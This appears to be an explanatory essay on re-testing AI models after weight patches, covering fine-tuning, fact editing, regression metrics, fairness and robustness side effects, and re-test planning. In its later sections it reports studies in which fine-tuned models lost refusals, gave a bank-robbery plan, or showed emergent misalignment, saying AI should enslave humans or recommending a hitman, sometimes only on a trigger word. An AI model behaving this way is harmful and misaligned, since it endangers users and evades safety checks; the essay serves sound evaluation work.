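# Re-testing AI models after their weights are patched: accuracy, bias, adversarial robustness and the model card

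## What a weight patch is and what a re-test has to check

A modern AI model, whether it labels photographs or writes text, consists mostly of numbers called weights. A training program sets their values by giving the model an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a paper on sorting political texts with language models, compares the weights to the coefficients that a statistician fits to data. The comparison mostly holds, although a statistician can usually say what each coefficient stands for, while nobody has labelled the billions of weights in a large language model. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of calculations that uses them) together determine what the model outputs.

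A weight patch is a change to an existing model's weights, made to correct a fault or add a behaviour. For example, if a hospital's image classifier misses one kind of fracture, or a chatbot gives out a dangerous recipe, the provider might adjust the weights until the fault disappears. Because the same weights also produce everything else the model does, the patch can damage behaviour the provider didn't mean to change. In a re-test, the tester looks for this damage by running the patched model and the baseline (the unpatched version, kept frozen) through the same tests and comparing their accuracy, differences in performance between groups of people, and resistance to attack.

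### Why nobody can correct a model by editing one line

A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. If an online shop applies a discount twice, the programmer changes the line responsible and can argue from the structure of the code that the log-in page, which never uses that line, will still work. Nobody can make that argument about a neural network. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), an early study of updates to language-processing models, attributes the difficulty to a lack of interpretability and functional decomposability: people cannot tell what a given weight does, and the network does not divide into parts with separate functions. A regression here is something the baseline did acceptably and the patched model does worse, not the statistical method of the same name. Software developers look for regressions by re-running the tests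 for whatever parts a change could have affected, but in a neural network that could be nearly anything.

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked whether the usual practice of vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a security hole tells the vendor and the vendor ships a patch, would still work for machine learning. They warned that patches to machine-learning systems often close the hole only partly, and are expensive or reduce performance. Their main example was a competition to harden image classifiers against faint noise patterns that trick them. The winning entry took extra training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and doctored images still fooled it more than half the time. They also reported that OpenAI had left a known bug in GPT-3,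 then its flagship language model, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Finally, they cautioned that a defence can move a weakness instead of removing it. For example, a classifier that has learned to resist images altered to hide a tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that are not there.

The point about expense is now out of date, because there are many more cheap patches and some need no training. The point about side effects has held up better. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on image classifiers and found none that combined the best repair with better accuracy and no loss on the other properties measured.

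### The main kinds of weight patch

The most common patch is fine-tuning, in which the provider collects examples of the right behaviour and resumes training on them. DeepRepair, one of the methods that You and colleagues tested, analyses the images a classifier gets wrong, generates more images in the same style and fine-tunes on those. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, whose effect is added to that of the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best-known adapter technique.

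Targeted editing tries to change a single stored fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring such edits, treats a fact as a triple, such as Rome, "is located in", Italy. A good edit changes only that fact, holds when a user rephrases the question, and leaves the model's overall quality intact. A method called ROME edits one matrix (a rectangular table of weights) in the model's middle layers. The matrix behaves somewhat like a lookup table in which, for example, a pattern standing for the Eiffel Tower is the key and a pattern standing for Paris is the value. ROME alters the matrix so that the key retrieves a different value. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts in one pass. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the mathematics of both methods fits the new facts but has no term to protect the facts already in the matrix.

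Similar algebra can change a behaviour as well as a fact. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) packages a safety fix for many fine-tuned versions of a language model as an update of the form

W′ = W ± λ v vᵀ W

where W is a weight matrix, v is a direction in the model's internal number space that goes with the behaviour in question, and λ sets the strength. Adding the term amplifies whatever the matrix writes along that direction; subtracting it at full strength removes it. One list of numbers, v, is enough to specify the edit, and yet the edit generally alters every entry of the matrix, so "small patch" can mean small to describe without meaning small in reach. The recipe starts with λ at 1 and goes lower only if a small set of trial prompts shows the model collapsing. That happened with one variant on a Qwen model, which ended up at 0.5.

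Repairing selected neurons or layers starts with finding the ones that contribute to the failure. Arachne, another method in the comparison by You and colleagues, looks for weights that influence the failing examples more than the correct ones, then searches for better values for only those weights. REASSURE instead builds a small patch network for the region of inputs around each failure and joins it to the original model, without a search.

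Unlearning is defined by its goal, which is to remove something from the model, such as a person's private data or instructions for making a weapon. The provider does this by further training or by editing. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging each weight across them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) used this kind of averaging to make updates less disruptive, so merging can reduce regressions as well as cause them.

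Compression belongs on the list because it gives users different weights from the ones that were tested. A provider compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and usually hopes that nothing else will change. It can do this by pruning, which deletes weights that seem to matter little, or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, so that 2.493827 might become 2.5.

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

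A provider can often deal with a fault without changing the weights. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. It can add a filter, often a second, smaller model, to block certain requests or answers. Or it can change how it serves the model, by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or by changing the documents the model can consult.

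*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses two criteria to separate the model from the rest of the system. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the deployed system and consists of trained parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). LoRA adapters meet both criteria, but system prompts, temperature settings and retrieval databases do not. Whether a filter belongs to the model depends on the case, since some filters follow hand-written rules and others have learned weights.

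A provider can withdraw a filter in minutes, and a filter affects only the requests and answers it blocks or alters. People who download the model's weights do not get the filter. A provider can withdraw a new system prompt just as easily, but the prompt accompanies every request and can shift any answer, so a change that leaves the weights alone can still have side effects.

Some fixes are hard to classify as weight patches. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) corrected safety faults by training a short prefix, a string of learned numbers that precedes every input. For Llama 2, the prefix amounted to 0.003 percent of the parameters. It seems to count as part of the model under Sun and colleagues' criteria, although the original weights do not change. However the fix is classified, the model needs re-testing because the prefix can affect any answer.

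Real updates also mix the two sorts of fix. In September 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced its language model V3.1 with a version called V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek (2025) said the update was meant to stop the model from mixing Chinese with English and producing stray characters, and to make it better at programming and web-search tasks. The new model's page lists old and new scores for twelve benchmarks, which are standard public tests. Nine scores rose and three fell. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but the score on the Chinese-language version fell from 49.2 to 45.0. DeepSeek changed the search agent's template and tools in the same release, so the scores alone do not show whether the new weights caused that drop.

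### Accuracy, subgroup gap and attack success rate

Accuracy is the plainest of the measures:

accuracy = items answered correctly ÷ all test items

The formula needs a rule for what counts as correct. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) checked the chosen option on multiple-choice questions and the final number on most arithmetic problems, and they ran generated programs against a set of tests with a five-second limit. Open-ended writing has no such rule, so the tester depends on human graders or another model.

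The subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between groups of people. With accuracy as the measure,

subgroup gap = | accuracy for group A − accuracy for group B |

Some researchers compare one group with the whole population instead, as You and colleagues do in their formal definition, and this choice can change the result considerably. In an invented example, group A supplies 90 percent of the test items and group B supplies the rest. The model is 92 percent accurate on group A and 82 percent accurate on group B, a gap of 10 points. Overall accuracy is 91 percent, so group A is 1 point from the average and group B is 9. A report that gave only group A's distance from the average would make the model seem to perform almost equally well on both groups.

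The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

For a chatbot, an attack is typically a prompt written to draw out something the model should refuse. For an image classifier, it is a slight change to an image that makes the model mislabel it. The attack success rate for a classifier depends on which images are counted in the denominator. You et al. count an attack as successful when the model labels the original image correctly and the altered one wrongly, then divide by all test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack. In another invented example, a baseline labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack overturns 200 of those; the patched model labels only 600 correctly, and the attack overturns 150. Over all images, the attack success rate falls from 20 to 15 percent.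 Among the images each model originally labeled correctly, it is 25 percent both times. The patched model is no more robust to the attack, and the overall rate fell only because the model had fewer correct labels to overturn.

### Four outcomes for every test item

All three measures are totals, so they don't show changes that cancel out. If a patch corrects thirty wrong answers and makes thirty correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. To find these changes, a tester has to compare the two models item by item. Each item has four possible outcomes, shown in the table with invented counts for a test of 1,000 items.

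| | Patched model right | Patched model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | Still right: 860 | Negative flip: 20 |
| **Baseline wrong** | Positive flip: 40 | Still wrong: 80 |

A negative flip is an item that the baseline got right and the patched model gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of items. In the table, accuracy rises from 88 to 90 percent, but twenty people who used to get a right answer now get a wrong one. The same table works for attacks if "right" means the model withstood the attempt.

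The terms come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers by a group at Amazon. The group compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both reached 78.3 percent accuracy, yet their results differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2 percent of all images, and the accuracy figure would not reveal them.

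Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu give examples from two successive generations of the Qwen model. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, while the newer one chose the howler monkey. On a school arithmetic problem about class fees, the older model correctly answered 7425 and the newer one answered 2925. A new generation is a much larger change than most patches, so a small edit may not cause such flips at the same rate.

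The negative flip rate expresses negative flips as a share of items, but researchers disagree about which items to include in the denominator. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right. In one study, You and colleagues define backward compatibility over the items the old model got right but measure it over all items. In the table, the rate is 2.0 percent of all items, or about 2.3 percent of those the baseline got right. The difference grows as the baseline gets worse. If the baseline was right half the time, the second rate is double the first.

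### The model card

A model card is a published document on a model's uses, test results and limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the proposal to 2018 and notes that mainly model makers use the format now. The readers are developers choosing a model to build on, researchers, and organisations judging the risk of adopting one. *Building Trust* (2024) adds auditors and the people who enforce an organisation's rules on running systems, who respond more slowly to problems when a card is missing. A system card does the same job for a model together with its surrounding safeguards. The reasoning is that much of the risk arises only once a model is part of a product. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for models whose weights anyone can download, with a box to tick if the provider expects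 users to fine-tune them. Even that card describes the model as released, so someone who downloads patched weights with the old card is reading test results for the unpatched model.

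## Why correcting one behaviour changes others

All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so a patch meant for one input also changes the outputs for others. A linear model, the simplest kind, is small enough that we can calculate by hand which inputs the patch affects and by how much.

### A linear model with three weights

Suppose a model describes each input with three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and has one weight for each, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃). It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product of the two lists:

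score(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The model answers yes if the score is above a threshold and no otherwise. The provider finds an input x whose score is too low by 1 and wants to raise it with the smallest possible change to the weights. Call that change d. The new score is (w + d)·x, so d·x has to equal 1. For given lengths, a dot product is largest when the two lists point in the same direction, so the shortest d that works points along x:

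d = x ÷ (x·x)

Here x·x is the squared length of x. Ordinary training on x alone would eventually produce the same change, because each training step in a linear model adds a multiple of x to the weights.

Every other input now goes through the changed weights too. The score of an input z moves by

d·z = (x·z) ÷ (x·x)

For example, let x = (1, 1, 0) and z = (1, 0, 1), which have only their first number in common. Then x·x is 2 and x·z is 1, so a patch that raises x's score by 1 also raises z's score by 0.5. If z's score was less than 0.5 below the threshold, its answer flips from no to yes, which is a negative flip if no was correct. The score of an input such as (0, 0, 1), which has nothing in common with x, doesn't change.

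The provider could protect z by choosing a different patch. The change d = (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) also raises the score of x by 1, and it leaves the score of z unchanged. But it is longer than the first patch (0.82 against 0.71), and it lowers the score of (0, 0, 1), which the first patch left alone, by 1/3. With three weights, the provider can fix x and protect at most two independent inputs. A real model has far more weights, but users send it far more kinds of input than anyone can list in advance.

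An answer flips when its score crosses the threshold. If a patch moves all scores by similar amounts, the answers that flip are mostly those whose scores were already close to the threshold, and some groups may have more of those than others. In another invented example, a patch lowers every score by 0.5 in two groups of 100 people each, all of whom should get a yes. If 4 people in group A and 15 in group B were less than 0.5 above the threshold before the patch, group B loses almost four times as many right answers as group A.

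The patch can also make attacks easier without changing any answers. Suppose an input scored 0.9 above the threshold before the patch and scores 0.4 above it afterwards. The answer is still right, so accuracy stays the same, but an attacker has to push the score less than half as far. In a linear model, the smallest change to the input that reaches the threshold has a length equal to the score's distance from the threshold divided by the length of w. A patch that lengthens w therefore also helps the attacker if the score's distance stays the same.

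### How far this carries over to deep networks

A deep network does not compute a single dot product, but for small enough changes to its weights it behaves almost as if it did. For each input there is a list, called the gradient, of how fast the score rises as each weight rises. If g(x) is the gradient for x, the smallest patch that raises x by 1 moves z by about

g(x)·g(z) ÷ g(x)·g(x)

This is the earlier formula with gradients in place of the inputs. Two inputs interfere with each other if their scores depend on the same weights in similar ways, even if a person sees no resemblance between them. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats the gradients as fixed, although they change as the weights do. It should therefore work better for one small edit than for a long training run.

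Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used a first-order analysis to ask why small edits to facts can do so much damage. A layer of a language model turns each input into a long list of numbers. Those lists vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an edit that is small overall can still be enormous compared with the normal variation in a quiet direction. Their measure of this is

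R = √n · |c| ÷ σ

where c is the edit's effect along a direction and σ/√n is the typical size of the signal there over n inputs. In every layer they list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ was more than four million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number. Higher values of R went with worse results for the editing method ROME, but not significantly for AlphaEdit, a later method meant to protect existing knowledge. Ren and colleagues themselves call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

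The first-order picture explains fine-tuning less well. If safety depends on d directions among a model's n weights, a random change puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, a tiny share in a model with billions of weights. Training on maths problems should then leave safety almost untouched. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training often does affect safety, because the gradient changes direction as training proceeds. Under the paper's assumptions, movement into the safety-sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Harm grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling a short run could multiply the harm by sixteen.

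Their experiments on models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters tested a score for how far a weight change overlaps with the sensitive directions, but did not measure that fourth power. After full fine-tuning, but not after training with LoRA adapters, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm.

### Sixteen repair methods on image classifiers

The widest comparison of side effects is still the one by You and colleagues. They collected 36 methods for repairing classifiers, excluded 20 that were too old or that they could not reproduce or adapt, and tested the other 16. Six of these retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two change particular layers, and eight change selected neurons (the small units that make up a layer, each with its own weights). They used five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), faces (UTKFace), two collections of everyday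 objects (CIFAR10 and CIFAR10S), and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The MNIST network had 8 layers and the ImageNet network had 249. They kept the repair and test images separate and ran each method three times.

They measured accuracy, attack success rate, negative flip rate, repair rate and average absolute odds difference. The repair rate is the share of the original errors that a method corrects. The printed formula divides by all test images, but the team reports a rate above 70 percent for a digit classifier that was already 97.9 percent accurate, so the figures must be shares of the errors. Average absolute odds difference is a fairness measure. It compares how confidently the model gives two groups the favourable label, separately for cases where that label is right and cases where it is wrong, and averages the two gaps.

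Only 11 of 63 pairings of method and dataset corrected more than 5 percent of the errors without losing accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model. The 63 exclude 17 of the 80 possible pairings of 16 methods and five datasets. The method could not run in 12 of those 17, and in the other 5, which had the worst damage, it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent.

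A patch that improves accuracy can still make a model less fair and easier to attack. A method called HUDD groups a model's failures by what the network was responding to, then retrains it on images similar to typical members of each group. On CIFAR10S, it raised accuracy by about 5 percent, or roughly 3.3 percentage points, but the attack success rate got 8.7 percent worse and the fairness measure 7 percent worse, both relative to the baseline. In addition, 6.6 percent of all test images were negative flips, which the original model classified correctly and the patched model got wrong. Since accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, about 9.9 percent of the images must have changed from wrong to right, or roughly three corrections for every two new errors.

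The largest fairness loss came from 3M, which searches for a minimal change to one part of the network. On UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute, it worsened the fairness measure by 44 percent. The loss was probably less serious than it sounds, because the measure went from about 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale that runs to 1. On the same dataset, 3M improved the attack success rate by 11 percent.

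Many of the results were harmless or good. Most methods barely affected fairness, and INNER, which adjusts neurons so that failing images produce internal features like those of correct ones, improved it by 34 percent on UTKFace, though it also raised the attack success rate on MNIST by 23 percent. Apricot trains several versions of the model, each on a different part of the training data, and moves the original model's weights towards those of the versions that get the failing cases right. On MNIST it corrected over 70 percent of the errors, raised accuracy slightly and cut the attack success rate by about 70 percent, with negative flips on only 0.4 percent of images. However, it took almost 14 hours, while several other methods took less than five minutes. On ImageNet, Apricot was one of the methods that reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent.

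Some of the robustness gains may be overstated. I-REPAIR lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR10 by 22 percent, but it also caused negative flips on 7.4 percent of the images, meaning the model classified them correctly before the repair and incorrectly afterwards. Part of the gain may have come from the model having fewer correct answers for an attack to overturn.

The study is narrower than its 16 methods suggest. All the models were image classifiers. The attacks had a fixed strength for each dataset, and nobody designed new ones for the repaired models. Only two datasets had groups to compare, and the groups in CIFAR10S are colour and greyscale images, so all the evidence about groups of people comes from UTKFace. The study also does not report whether the images that flipped had been near the threshold, so it supports the general mechanism but does not test that prediction. You and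 colleagues found that combining the old and new models' outputs reduced the side effects, which suggests that some are avoidable.

### Editing facts in language models

A model can pass the usual checks on a knowledge edit, including the check that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and still be badly damaged. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and editing method. Three combinations ended at chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while the edits themselves still scored 100 percent.

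The damage to a model's other abilities can grow sharply with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that with ROME, it lost 2.7 points on reasoning tests after 10 edits and nearly its whole score after 100. The model held up well after the same 100 edits with AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge, much as the second patch to the linear model left z alone. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, reported similar results. Models edited with AlphaEdit kept most general abilities after 100 edits, while LLaMA models edited with the older method MEMIT scored zero on trivia and school arithmetic and sometimes produced only random punctuation.

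However, the protection seems to fail when the number of edits is large. In Anand's experiment, AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance level after 1,000 edits, and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports substantial damage when AlphaEdit or MEMIT changed thousands of facts at once. The studies used different models and settings, so they don't establish a safe number of edits.

Anand's more worrying result concerns an adapter with gentle settings that appeared harmless on MMLU, where the model still scored exactly 62.75 percent after 1,000 edits. However, the model had become markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Anand also tested it on 174 facts that no edit had touched, giving it a document about each one and measuring how strongly it favoured its remembered answer or the document's. The model had become much worse at judging which documents to believe, and its confidence had become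 a poorer guide to whether it was right. When it answered questions from a small document library, accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. This was a harsh test, since every question brought up an outdated document and a deliberately misleading one along with the correct one.

Some newer methods do better, at least in their inventors' tests. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) limits how far the edited model departs from the original, and reports that general abilities survived thousands of edits to LLaMA3-8B. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* reports nearly full retention after 10,000 edits with its method. Both papers relied on tests of general ability, and a test of that kind did not detect the damage from Anand's adapter.

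Edits can also damage earlier edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one at a time under realistic conditions, and all but one of the methods produced the new facts correctly an average of only 9.3 percent of the time. A provider can avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and supplying corrected facts as text. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, a simple retrieval system of this kind gave the new fact 90 percent of the time after a long series of updates, compared with 46 percent for AlphaEdit. Such systems generally take longer to answer each question.

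### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

By 2024 researchers had shown that fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data could partly remove a model's safety training, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts. In the most thorough recent test, from November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave each one 288 harmful requests (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). They trained most versions with LoRA on 1,600 ordinary examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

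The choice of training data strongly affected how much refusals weakened. Training the seven main models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 resulting LoRA versions, by a median of 22 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a plan for robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of the models, OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions also did little harm.

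Even so, maths problems cannot be assumed to be safe training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on GSM8K in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which Cao and colleagues saw none. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the disagreement. Chance also plays a part, since three of Cao and colleagues' runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by up to 26 points. If a provider tests one run and releases another, the test results may therefore not apply to the model that users get.

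The team trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the two kinds of request had moved much closer together in the versions that refused less. This suggests that those versions still carried the information that a request was harmful, but that it had less influence on the answer, though the team makes no claim about cause. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from a different analysis in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that the damage was concentrated in the late layers that turn such information into a refusal, and that it does not require unusual training examples that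 conflict with safety.

The probe also partly tests the prediction that inputs near the threshold flip first, and the results give it little support. The requests that got through differed from the rest in how far fine-tuning had moved them, and they were not mainly requests the original model had scored as borderline. In some models, the original scores predicted which requests would get through little better than chance, and in others only moderately well. This is compatible with the linear model, where a flip depends on both the distance to the threshold and the size of the shift, but it means that a tester can't find the damage by checking only borderline requests.

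### Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct broadly

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

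In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant's intentions. A patch made from good examples probably doesn't carry this risk, but a provider may not notice that some of its examples are bad. In later work that Betley and colleagues review, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips had a similar effect, with misaligned answers in up to 40 percent of cases. One group found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Most of these datasets were at least partly machine-written, so it is less clear how often ordinary human errors would have the same effect.

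A standard safety test could easily miss the problem, because the models trained on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, and some versions misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger word. Misaligned answers also became more common when the team asked its questions in the format of the training data, for instance by requesting an answer as Python code. This is roughly what the overlap formula predicts, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared how narrow fine-tuning shifted the models' internal numbers on training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and found moderate to high overlap. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment.

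### Whether small or local patches are safer

Changing fewer weights does not reliably reduce the damage. In the image study by You and colleagues, methods that adjust selected neurons lowered accuracy by 1 percent on average, while those that retrain or fine-tune the whole model raised it slightly. According to the review by Betley and colleagues, a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest that LoRA allows, can cause emergent misalignment. In the image study, the two methods that confine the patch to particular layers had the lowest average negative flip rate, 0.9 percent of all images, but they also corrected the fewest errors. One of them, 3M, had a 44 percent fairness loss.

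In a more direct test of size and location, Anand made random changes of the same size as the edits, in the same layers. These did almost no harm, so the harm came from the direction of the edits. MEMIT had changed five layers. Applying its changes to any one of them alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed documents, and the five separate effects added up to less than a tenth of the combined effect. Under a first-order approximation, they would add up to roughly the combined effect, so this is also evidence that the approximation no longer held. A team that checked such a patch one layer at a time would have missed the problem.

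There is better support for making fewer and less drastic edits. In tests by Ren and colleagues, ten edits did much less damage than a hundred, and You and colleagues found that methods that changed the model more extensively tended to cause more negative flips. Cao and colleagues found more harmful compliance after full fine-tuning than after LoRA on the same two models (41 to 71 percent versus 23 to 34 percent for Qwen3-8B), but the two used different learning rates, so the number of weights trained may not be the reason. Cautious methods can also correct fewer errors. GenMuNN, the most cautious of the 16 image methods, caused almost no negative flips but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

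Developers of localised repairs often report small losses, but their measurements may leave out other behaviours that the repair changed. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, locate the neurons most responsible for a fault and adjust only those, typically losing less than 2 percent of accuracy. They count a repair as successful if it fixes the chosen fault and keeps accuracy within a set tolerance. A fairness repair could meet both conditions and still make the model much easier to attack.

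## Planning the re-test: what to freeze, what to run and when

Since a patch can damage almost any behaviour, the tester needs a comparison in which the patch is the only difference. If the original and patched models ran with different prompts or on different test software, nobody can tell which difference changed the scores. The steps below are in the order a tester would prepare them, and all the preparation should be finished before anyone looks at the patched model's results.

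### Identify both versions exactly

A hash identifies a model file by its contents. It is a short string calculated from the file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. A file name is not enough, because someone can replace the file and keep the name. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with cybersecurity agencies in five countries, advises organisations to hash every release and to keep models, settings and tests in a system that tracks changes. If the patch is an adapter, or if the provider quantises the model before serving it, the adapter or quantised file needs its own hash.

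The same weights can give different answers under different settings, so the tester also records the system prompt, the temperature, any limits on reasoning or answer length, the filters and their thresholds, and the tools and documents available to the model.

Numerical precision also belongs on the list because computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition can change with the type of GPU (the chip that runs most large models), the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The tiny difference that results can change the output when two possible next words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 50 percent and "have" 44 percent. In the other,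 "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that word on.

The team ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with each model always outputting the most probable next word. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. On a larger maths test, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition problems disappeared. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit formats on a single GPU also changes a model's answers, although repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers when the model handled one request at a time.

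A customer who uses a model over the internet can't record most of this. Soto Valero (2026) writes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that you can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it. The customer can at least alternate between the two versions during the test, so that a change in the service is likely to affect both.

### Run the baseline again

Comparing the patched model with the baseline's old scores, instead of running the baseline again, can mislead because a model's score can change a great deal while the model stays the same. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different test software. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5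 rose by 55 percent. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance. But when it ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software, two of them did significantly worse with the new software.

METR re-scored only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A provider that wants to re-run its baseline has to keep the old weights and the software needed to run them.

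Both versions also need the same computing resources when tested. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on the same programming tasks under six resource settings. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some failures under strict limits were crashes unrelated to the model, and others came from approaches that needed more memory than the test allowed. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences below 3 percentage points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

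Even with matching set-ups, one run of each version is rarely enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they counted. It is therefore sensible to compare runs of the unpatched model with each other first. If two of them differ by 3 points, a 3-point drop in one run of the patched model is weak evidence of damage.

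### Test the version that users will get

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the company's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next word, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company then committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

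A re-test on a laboratory copy would miss faults like these, so at least part of it should go through the same servers and software as users' requests. This conflicts a little with advice from Yuan and colleagues, who recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone doing a single run. That is a good way to isolate the effect of the new weights, but if users will get a 16-bit model, the release decision should depend mainly on repeated 16-bit runs, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for testers who have the resources.

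The tester should also run the safety tests with the filters switched off. If a filter blocks harmful answers from both versions, a test of the whole product can miss that the patch made the model more likely to write them. This matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Keep some tests back and set the limits first

Developers usually try several patches and keep the one with the best scores, which alone makes that patch look better than it is. If a developer tested twenty patches on 200 questions, and all were really 90 percent accurate, chance would typically move each score by about 2 points. If chance affected each patch independently, the best score would typically be about 94 percent, but the gain would disappear on new questions. Someone other than the patch's developer should therefore keep some tests in reserve. A test can no longer serve this purpose once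 the developer has seen its results and tried again.

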